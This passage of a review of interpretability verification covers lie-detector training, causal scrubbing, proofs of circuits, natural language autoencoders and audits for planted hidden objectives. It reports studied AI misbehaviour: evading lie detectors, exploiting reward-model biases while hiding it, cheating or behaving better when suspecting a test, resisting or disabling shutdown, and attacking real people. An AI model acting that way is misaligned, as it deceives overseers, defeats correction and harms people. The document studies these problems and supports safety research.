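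Results also depend on the accuracy of the probe and the intensity of the training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. GRPO produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector missed many lies, but honest models when the detector was more accurate or the penalty for departing from the original model was strong. DPO, which explores less because it learns from a fixed set of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave still recommend keeping an additional monitor out of training. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) found that probes remained usable after preference-based training, and that retrained probes regained high accuracy after other kinds of training.

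An old probe can fail for reasons other than training against it. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning also makes probes less accurate, and that retraining them restores most of the lost accuracy. A newly trained probe is therefore a fairer test of whether the information is still there, although it can't show that the model uses it. Retraining also requires correctly labelled examples. If training has left a model with lies that nobody recognises, those lies won't be correctly labelled for a new probe to learn from.

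## Checking a claimed pathway against known answers and by proof

Correct labels are hard to get for pathways too, because an ordinarily trained network has no known correct pathway to compare against. Researchers can instead test their methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. For an ordinary network, they can test an explanation on a sample of inputs or prove a claim about every input within stated limits.

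### Networks with a known algorithm

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what MLPs and attention heads can do. Tracr turns each operation on a single position into an MLP and each operation that moves information between positions into an attention head, then arranges these in layers. Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream.

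One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so after "xacx" it gives 2/4. In the compiled transformer, an MLP writes a 1 at every x and a 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over the positions so far. The residual stream holds 14 numbers, 12 for the input and two for these results. We know how this network works on every input the program accepts because the compiler built the algorithm into it. Miller and colleagues found that search methods can recover such a circuit perfectly if the answer key uses the same ablation as the search.

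Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, since most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method could therefore do well on a compiled transformer and fail on a trained one. To address this, they trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits, 85 taken from compiled programs and one from a simplified account of the indirect-object task.

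They started from interchange intervention training, which rewards a network for responding to swaps as an algorithm does, and found a gap in it. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, with one unit, u, holding x. Training could instead produce

output = 3u + 2 + v − w

where v and w also hold x. If x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source, swapping u gives 17, which is what the algorithm predicts, because v and w cancel. But swapping v alone changes the output from 5 to 9, although v isn't in the intended circuit. In the strict version of the training, the researchers also swap parts outside the circuit and penalise any change in the answer. With the ordinary version, parts outside the circuit often affected the output. With the strict version, they almost never did.

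Gupta and colleagues then scored search methods by how reliably they ranked edges in the true circuit above edges outside it. On 16 of the models, ACDC, which ablates one edge at a time, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. If we picked one score at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits found by hand, had not shown which was better. Edge attribution patching did poorly, but the version that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

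This ranking may not hold for larger models. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks until they responded perfectly to swaps, which left very small gradients and may have put gradient methods at a disadvantage. Each network also performs only one task, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks.

The known circuits describe only how the networks respond when a part's value is swapped between inputs like those they were trained on. When the researchers set parts to zero instead, some parts outside the circuits also mattered. In one model, zeroing the median part outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. A part that adds the same amount on every input has no effect in a swap, but later layers may still depend on that amount.

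### Benchmarks on ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks, five language models and two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes or a score for every component. The benchmark scores each method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so a method does well if even its small circuits behave like the full model. In the causal variable track, researchers submit a place in the network and a way of re-describing the activations there. The benchmark then changes the variable and checks whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm predicts.

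Attribution patching and methods that learn which parts to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search did best at finding variables, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that competitors later improved on these results. They got better at finding circuits by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contributions were unstable, and they made large gains in finding variables by using non-linear methods.

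The gains for circuits are easier to trust, since unstable scores were a known source of error. The gains for variables are ambiguous because a non-linear map can fit an algorithm to a network that doesn't run it. A higher score could come from a better description of the network or from a map that computes more of the algorithm itself. We can't tell which from the benchmark, because nobody knows the true pathways of these models. Scores also apply only to the benchmark's prompts and interventions, and those on the circuit track have the problems of faithfulness scores, which sometimes rank the worse circuit higher.

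### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests an explanation by what it implies is irrelevant. If an explanation says that a part of the network carries only one fact about the input, we should be able to replace that part's activation with one from any other input for which the same fact holds. The procedure is:

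1. Write the explanation as a small graph of variables and match each variable to a part of the network.
2. Take an input and work backwards from the output. For each matched part, pick a random input that gives its variable the same value, and use the activation from that input.
3. For each part that the explanation leaves out, use the activation from a random input.
4. Run the rest of the network and record the loss.
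5. Average over many inputs and calculate the share of the loss recovered.

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss is the model's loss when we shuffle its outputs between inputs. If the random loss is 1.1, the original loss 0.1 and the scrubbed loss 0.3, the explanation recovers 80% of the difference between the random and original losses.

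In the handmade network for the pairs task, h1 and h2 are supposed to carry only whether the first pair matches, and h3 and h4 only whether the second does. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), h3 and h4 are 0 and 1. We can replace them with their values on (0, 0, 1, 0), which are 1 and 0, because the second pair differs in that input too. The network still outputs 0.01, which means "no", so the explanation passes. Suppose someone claims instead that h3 and h4 don't matter. We could then take their values from any input. The second pair in that input would match half the time, and the network would do no better than guessing.

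An explanation can recover all of the loss and still be uninformative. For example, the explanation that the answer depends somehow on the whole input treats no two different inputs as equivalent, so it permits no replacements and recovers 100% of the loss. A high score is therefore more informative when the explanation permits many replacements.

Effects that cancel can also hide errors in an explanation. In the network that computes 3u + 2 + v − w, an explanation that leaves out v and w passes if we take both from the same random input, but fails if we take them from different ones. Averaging the loss over inputs can also hide errors, when scrubbing raises the loss on some inputs and lowers it on others.

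Causal scrubbing also compares only outputs. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) object that neither causal scrubbing nor interchange intervention accuracy directly checks whether the network's intermediate states match those in the explanation. Parasite features show why this check matters, and Sutter and colleagues conclude from them that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient.

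### Checking every step

Palumbo and colleagues treat both the network and its explanation as a series of steps, and they propose four axioms that a valid explanation should satisfy. The function α translates activations into the explanation's symbols, and γ translates the symbols back. Each axiom compares either internal states or final answers, and tests either a single step or all the steps so far.

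| | A single step | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Translated internal states agree | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The final answer survives the replacement | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

To test prefix replaceability, for example, we run the explanation from the start up to some step, turn the result into activations with γ and let the network finish. The network should give its usual answer on all but a share ε of inputs. Testing each step separately isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If ten steps each fail on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation fails on half of all inputs.

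Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, a logic problem. Each formula uses up to five variables and has ten clauses, such as "(x1 or not x2)", joined by "and". The model must determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true, and it was right on 99.76% of test formulas. In their explanation, the first layer parses the formula into a list of clauses, 34 neurons in the second layer evaluate the formula under the 32 possible assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

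They described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists, for each neuron, assignments that activate it. The more detailed one uses decision trees, in which some assignments can also make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

| Description of the neurons | Wrong about the internal state | Changes the final answer |
|---|---|---|
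| Simple lists | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A test based on answers alone would have favoured the simple lists, which are much worse at describing what the neurons do. This is probably the best argument for checking internal states separately. Both descriptions also relied on γ exaggerating the strength of active neurons. When γ gave these neurons a normal strength, replacing them changed 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees.

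Their second case was a published explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The model turns each number into positions on several circles and combines them with trigonometric identities. The explanation matched the model perfectly on the test questions, but this depended on which internal states the researchers counted as equal. For the middle step, they counted two states as equal if both had the same effects later in the computation. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for that step was 100%. The looser rule ignores variation that doesn't affect the answer, but it also makes the check on internal states partly a check on outputs.

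### Why 10,000 successes may not be enough

All these tests use samples, so a perfect score doesn't prove that an explanation always holds. In the 2-SAT study, the first layer's reading of the clauses matched the explanation on every test formula, but the reported error limit was still 0.0000374. If an explanation fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n is 10,000 and p is about 0.0003. So 10,000 successes rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still use another pathway about 300 times a day.

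Suppose a model follows the claimed pathway except when its input contains a rare trigger, such as a particular phrase.

| How often the trigger occurs | Chance that 10,000 tests include it | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.995% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

Addition has natural triggers of this kind. A long carry can go wrong when five given columns all sum to 9, which happens in about one in 100,000 problems with random digits. A test of 10,000 random sums has about a 90% chance of including no such case. Testers who know about long carries can include them on purpose, but they can't do this for a trigger nobody has thought of.

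The calculation also assumes that the model's future inputs will resemble the test inputs. But someone who knows the trigger can use it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary text. A sampled claim, such as "the explanation held on 10,000 inputs drawn this way", therefore can't exclude a trigger. That requires a universal claim, "the explanation holds for every input in this set", which we can establish only by checking every input or finding a proof.

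### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

The simplest way to prove that a network is accurate is to run it on every possible input. This requires no understanding of the network but is usually far too slow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how a network works to shorten such proofs.

In one study, researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The models give more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. On the input (19, 19, 19, 20), the 20 gets 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53%, of the attention.

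Because the attention shares add up to one, the head outputs a weighted average, so the model's answers on some inputs determine its answers on others. For example, suppose the model answers 20 on every input that ends in 7, has 20 as its maximum and contains at most one other number, either 5 or 9. Then it must also answer 20 on (5, 9, 20, 7). Gross and colleagues prove this for any transformer of this type, so they need to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

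They get a still shorter proof by considering only pairs of numbers and assuming that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage. Ordinary ablation gives those parts average or random values instead. If the model must still give the right answer in the worst case, it will do so whatever values those parts take. Otherwise, they count the input as an error.

| What the proof checks | Approximate operations | Average accuracy it guarantees |
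|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers, with worst-case assumptions | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The third is 16 times shorter than the second but loses another 25 points. Without one improvement, the third would guarantee only 34.9%. That improvement relies on the finding that some quantities inside the model barely change with some of the inputs. This better understanding of the model roughly doubled the guarantee with a proof of about the same length.

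These proofs guarantee a model's accuracy even if the explanation is wrong. The researchers prove that their calculation never overstates any model's accuracy, so a bad explanation can only lower the guarantee. The proofs are therefore only indirect evidence for the pathway. Running the model on every input gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so a high guarantee supports an explanation only if the proof is much shorter than checking every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method partly because it measures accuracy and simplicity together, and researchers can apply it to explanations they found in other ways.

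Worst-case assumptions overstate the error more and more as networks grow. If we add up 100 errors that are each +1 or −1 at random, the total is typically around 10 in size, but the worst case is 100. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately. The actual error stayed small, but their limit on it was orders of magnitude larger, which made the guarantee too weak to be useful. They had no short explanation for why the errors should cancel, and they suspect that often there isn't one. They suggest estimating the typical error instead, which would give up both certainty and the universal claim.

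### Proofs that separate rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine reorderings. Each network receives two ways of reordering five objects and must output the result of applying both. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

Earlier researchers had explained such networks in different ways. One explanation, the coset explanation, is that each neuron treats certain families of reorderings alike. Wu and colleagues found additional structure. In their idealised version of the network, a candidate answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so a single run gives the right answer's lead on all 14,400 questions. They then calculate how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If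 the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the difference in scores can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If the lead could shrink by 6, the guarantee doesn't cover that question.

The researchers trained 100 networks. Their proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for checking every question. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Many in that half departed from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons it requires, so the failed proofs revealed gaps that the researchers might otherwise have missed.

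A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network, although earlier intervention experiments had been consistent with that explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network where they knew the explanation was false, and the results were still consistent with it. The interventions could have refuted the explanation, but their success was weak evidence for it. A tight guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a useless guarantee may only mean that the researchers made needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

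### Circuits that hold throughout a region

Formal verification tools can also search a range of inputs for a counterexample without needing an explanation of the algorithm. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) applied one to circuits in small image classifiers. They joined the full network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. The tool then checks whether any image within a small distance of a given one makes the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If it proves that none does, the circuit matches the full network to within that tolerance on all the infinitely many images in that region.

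Circuits that had passed a test on sampled images often failed this one.

| Image dataset | Sampled circuits that held throughout the region | Average time to find a sampled circuit | Average time to find a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

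All the proven circuits held, by construction, and they were only slightly larger than the sampled ones, with about 16 neurons instead of 13 on MNIST, for example. The sampled circuits failed after small changes to images that the researchers had already tested, without any rare triggers.

Whether a circuit holds also depends on the values that replace the excluded parts. When Hadad and colleagues checked every value those parts could take on images in the region, only 38% to 58% of circuits found with zero ablation still held. For mean ablation, the range was 33% to 63%. This check is stricter than using a single ablation because the circuit has to hold for a whole range of replacements.

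They also show why removing parts one at a time can leave a circuit too large. Suppose a circuit combines three parts with XOR. One part outputs x2 and the other two both output x1, so the x1s cancel and the circuit outputs x2. Removing any single part makes the output wrong, but removing both copies of x1 leaves it correct. Under certain conditions, a circuit that is correct for every input and every replacement value in a region stays correct when we add parts to it. One-at-a-time removal then can't end with a circuit from which a group of parts could still be removed.

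### What a bounded guarantee can cover

Researchers can use formal methods to try to prove a narrow property of a model over a limited set of inputs. For instance, they might try to show that, on any prompt of a certain form, a circuit can't use one feature unless another is active. The case for formal methods doesn't depend on proving that a model will never do anything harmful. Nobody has a mathematical definition of harm, and there are far too many possible prompts to cover.

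For some sets of inputs, researchers could run every case. A sentence template with two different names from a list of 100, one of 20 places and one of 20 objects gives 3.96 million prompts, which a small language model could process. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts, too many for any computer to run. A universal claim about free text therefore needs a proof that covers many inputs at once. So far, researchers have such proofs mainly for toy transformers and small classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools can't yet handle the most capable models.

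A claim about every input can also be true of several explanations at once. In the XOR network, which has only four possible inputs, it was true of 85 circuits. A proof can rule out a hidden trigger within the chosen set of inputs, but it shows which pathway the network uses only if the property it proves is about the pathway itself.

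## Whether a frontier model's reasoning can be verified

Developers of the most capable models have to use samples, partial descriptions and tests of behaviour to decide whether a model reasons as they intended. They have no proofs about the pathways it uses to reach its answers.

Suppose a model reviews code for security flaws. Researchers examine 500 of its reviews and find that features for a flaw activate features for reporting it every time. To conclude that the model reviews code honestly, they have to assume four things:

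1. Their account leaves out nothing important. A separate route might stop the model from reporting flaws that it planted itself.
2. The same pathway operates on code they haven't examined.
3. Their labels are right. The "flaw" features might respond to any unusual code.
4. The model works in the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

### What a partial account can support

An incomplete account of a model's computation can be enough to show that something is wrong. If features for deception change an answer, that is a problem whatever the rest of the network does. But to show that no deception took place, researchers need an account that covers every place where it could have occurred. Showing that a model reasons as intended requires the same kind of coverage.

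Current accounts fall well short of that, since learned features reproduce a model's activations only approximately. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that it has seen no sign that these errors are disappearing. Larger dictionaries capture new concepts in the activity that smaller ones left unexplained, so the unexplained part isn't just noise. Self-repair adds to the difficulty, because a second route may appear only after researchers remove the first.

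A readable pathway may not carry over to new inputs. Classifiers built from a few interpretable features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, although the DeepMind team had predicted they would. Testing more inputs helps, but a sample can still miss a rare trigger.

### Turning activations into text

A person or a model usually labels a feature by looking at examples of when it is active. These labels can be wrong, as one was in the study of how Claude adds. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced at Anthropic in May 2026, describes an activation directly in sentences.

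An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. Training works as follows:

1. Run ordinary text through the original model, which stays fixed, and record activations h at one layer.
2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each activation.
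3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an estimate, ĥ.
4. Adjust the reconstructor's weights to bring ĥ closer to h.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser favour descriptions that led to small errors.

Both copies serve to reduce the same loss, and the usual score compares it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

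If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

The verbaliser wrote nonsense at first because it had never received an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read passages that broke off partway and described what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at that point. This training brought the variance explained to 30–40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 60–80%. A penalty for departing too far from the starting model helped keep the text readable.

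The descriptions have led to discoveries that researchers could confirm in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

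In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and an attribution graph showed the same thing.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. Opus 4.6 was asked for a random odd number, but it nearly always gave an even one when its instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in a description, reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit didn't specify which number to give, so the description had apparently captured something the model used to choose. But the behaviour was fragile, and it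 seems impossible to reproduce through the public version of the model.

### Why a false description can reconstruct well

Training rewards a description for its effect on the reconstructor, whether or not the description is true. If the two copies came to use "Tuesday" for Spanish and "Wednesday" for French, the description "It is Tuesday" could give a perfect reconstruction and still be false.

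Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes of this kind by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so the finished NLAs rely mostly on ordinary meaning. But in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

Ordinary falsehoods are a bigger problem. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention. This detail may still help the reconstructor by pointing to the right country and period. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but false claims related to the passage helped more than unrelated false ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly the same as reconstruction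 improved, so a better reconstruction score is not evidence that the descriptions are more accurate.

We can check a claim about a passage by reading the passage, but we can't check a claim about what the model was thinking that way. The researchers put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur at neighbouring positions, because such claims about the text were more often true. They haven't shown that the same rule works for claims about reasoning. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

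### Audits of models with planted objectives

Researchers can get around the lack of known answers by planting an objective in a model and asking auditors to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others did this with a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained it on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. The auditors had to discover the motive behind odd behaviour such as adding chocolate to recipes.

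Auditors who didn't know the objective sometimes found it, but the DeepMind team points out that these auditors had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious documents. Some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of that data. In later work that supports this criticism, automated auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the planted documents but failed with one trained on other text.

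Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the test without this help. Their auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use an NLA trained only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with NLAs found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other interpretability tools. When auditors could search the documents used in the first stage of training, searching worked well by itself and NLAs added nothing.

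This is progress on a hard version of the task, but most attempts failed, so a clean result from such an audit would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and an audit finds 15% of these objectives and never raises a false alarm. Passing the audit would lower the chance that a model has one only from 10% to 8.6%. Twenty independent audits would find 96% of the hidden objectives, but repeated audits by the same agent with the same tools would probably miss the same ones.

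The successes are also weaker evidence of how the model reached a particular answer than of what it had learned. The verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned about the fictitious study too. When it named the study, the name may have come from its own training and not from the activation. That hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens a claim that the model added chocolate to a particular recipe because of the study. The results also depend on which layer researchers examine, since an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

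### When a model suspects a test

Auditors see a model's behaviour only during an audit, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but according to the DeepMind team, the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The direction might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused some of the increase. The DeepMind team doubts this but considers it important to check.

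NLAs can find signs that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't write this down. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as test-aware if any description referred to the situation as a test. By this measure, Anthropic found awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never expressed it. The rate was 26% on a well-known set of programming problems and under 1% in real conversations. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

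These percentages are useful mainly for comparing conditions. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the NLA flagged fewer responses than those in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, because the 50 sampled positions often missed the relevant sentence.

The problem has grown with newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being evaluated, or that it acted differently as a result. But in 1,000 tests, there would be only about 40 in which the model didn't consider the possibility. If it behaved well in all 40, testers could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates of misbehaviour above about 7%.

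cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of Anthropic's own audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those for Claude Opus 5.5, a judge found that internal readings connected test awareness to something the model chose to do. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't correct the other results for the effect.

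A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment.

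A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from good behaviour much more than the evidence from bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. In simulated repeats of the incident, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, since a model that uses invalid reasons to conclude that nobody is real could do the same outside a test.

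### Complete understanding or useful tools

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It had found progress towards that goal, including its own, disappointing, while partial understanding had already proved useful. It now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a planted objective. According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes a fairly similar approach but starts with open-ended exploration and uses such tasks mainly as a final check. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and it tries to confirm NLA findings by other methods before fully trusting them. It considers NLAs too computationally intensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

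The case for the DeepMind team's change of aim rests largely on which methods have worked. The direction that exposed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of effort. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind team read its chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. The team explained the behaviour and tested the explanation without examining any activations. Neel Nanda, who helped found the field and works at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

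Leo Gao, lead author of OpenAI's work on sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares current methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger shows at once which assumptions were wrong. The difference matters most when two hypotheses predict the same behaviour, as when a model might be scheming. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working. The shutdown case gives this some support, because a follow-up by another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification.

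He thinks the goal is precise enough to measure. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the ones an explanation predicts, or use causal scrubbing, and see how much performance drops. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests that he and others can devise, which he takes as a sign that the field still has clear targets. He grants that full understanding may be impossible.

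A commenter on Gao's post argues that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the answer. If defenders of Gao's approach settle for a strong but fallible argument instead, the commenter sees little difference from the pragmatic approach. This is a good objection to the promise of certainty, but it is weaker against Gao's other point, since developers who partly understand why a method works could still foresee its failure.

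*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises the new strategy from the opposite position. It argues that methods for understanding models take a lot of resources, so they lose when researchers compare them with less demanding methods that only need to change behaviour. It also says that NLAs fail by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be invented. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge both faults. But NLAs don't fail as practical tools, because they beat the alternatives at finding the planted motive and led researchers to the faulty training data.

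The two camps agree that current accounts are incomplete and that researchers need objective tests to avoid fooling themselves. They disagree about how long partial tools will keep working as models change, and whether a much fuller understanding could arrive in time to matter. The DeepMind team says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably works on an important task, so reverse-engineering could prove the team wrong by succeeding where simple methods fail. Gao doesn't name a result that would change his mind, but his case would be much weaker if scores on the strict tests stayed at zero after years of work. It would be much stronger if tools that work today failed without warning on later models.

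### Internal evidence in audits and certificates

Others want regulators, insurers and buyers to start using evidence from inside models now. They argue that a certificate based only on behaviour can't distinguish a model that reasons as intended from one that behaves well when its input looks like a test. They want developers to design models so that auditors can check causal claims about them, and to give auditors more access than customers. Private certification could then complement public regulation, and better tools could raise the standard over time.

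The danger is that a certificate would give people more confidence than the tools justify. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. A good score on a benchmark such as MIB, which tests methods on a few narrow tasks, doesn't show that a method would find a hidden objective in a frontier model.

Testers could settle part of this dispute by planting hidden objectives in some models and giving auditors a mixture of models with and without them, unlabelled. Internal evidence would belong in certification if auditors who had it found more of the objectives, with no more false alarms, than auditors who saw only behaviour. Otherwise, the proposal would be premature. The NLA experiment is a first result in the proposal's favour, but it used only one model, which had a hidden objective, so it can't show how often auditors would report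 a hidden objective in a model that has none.
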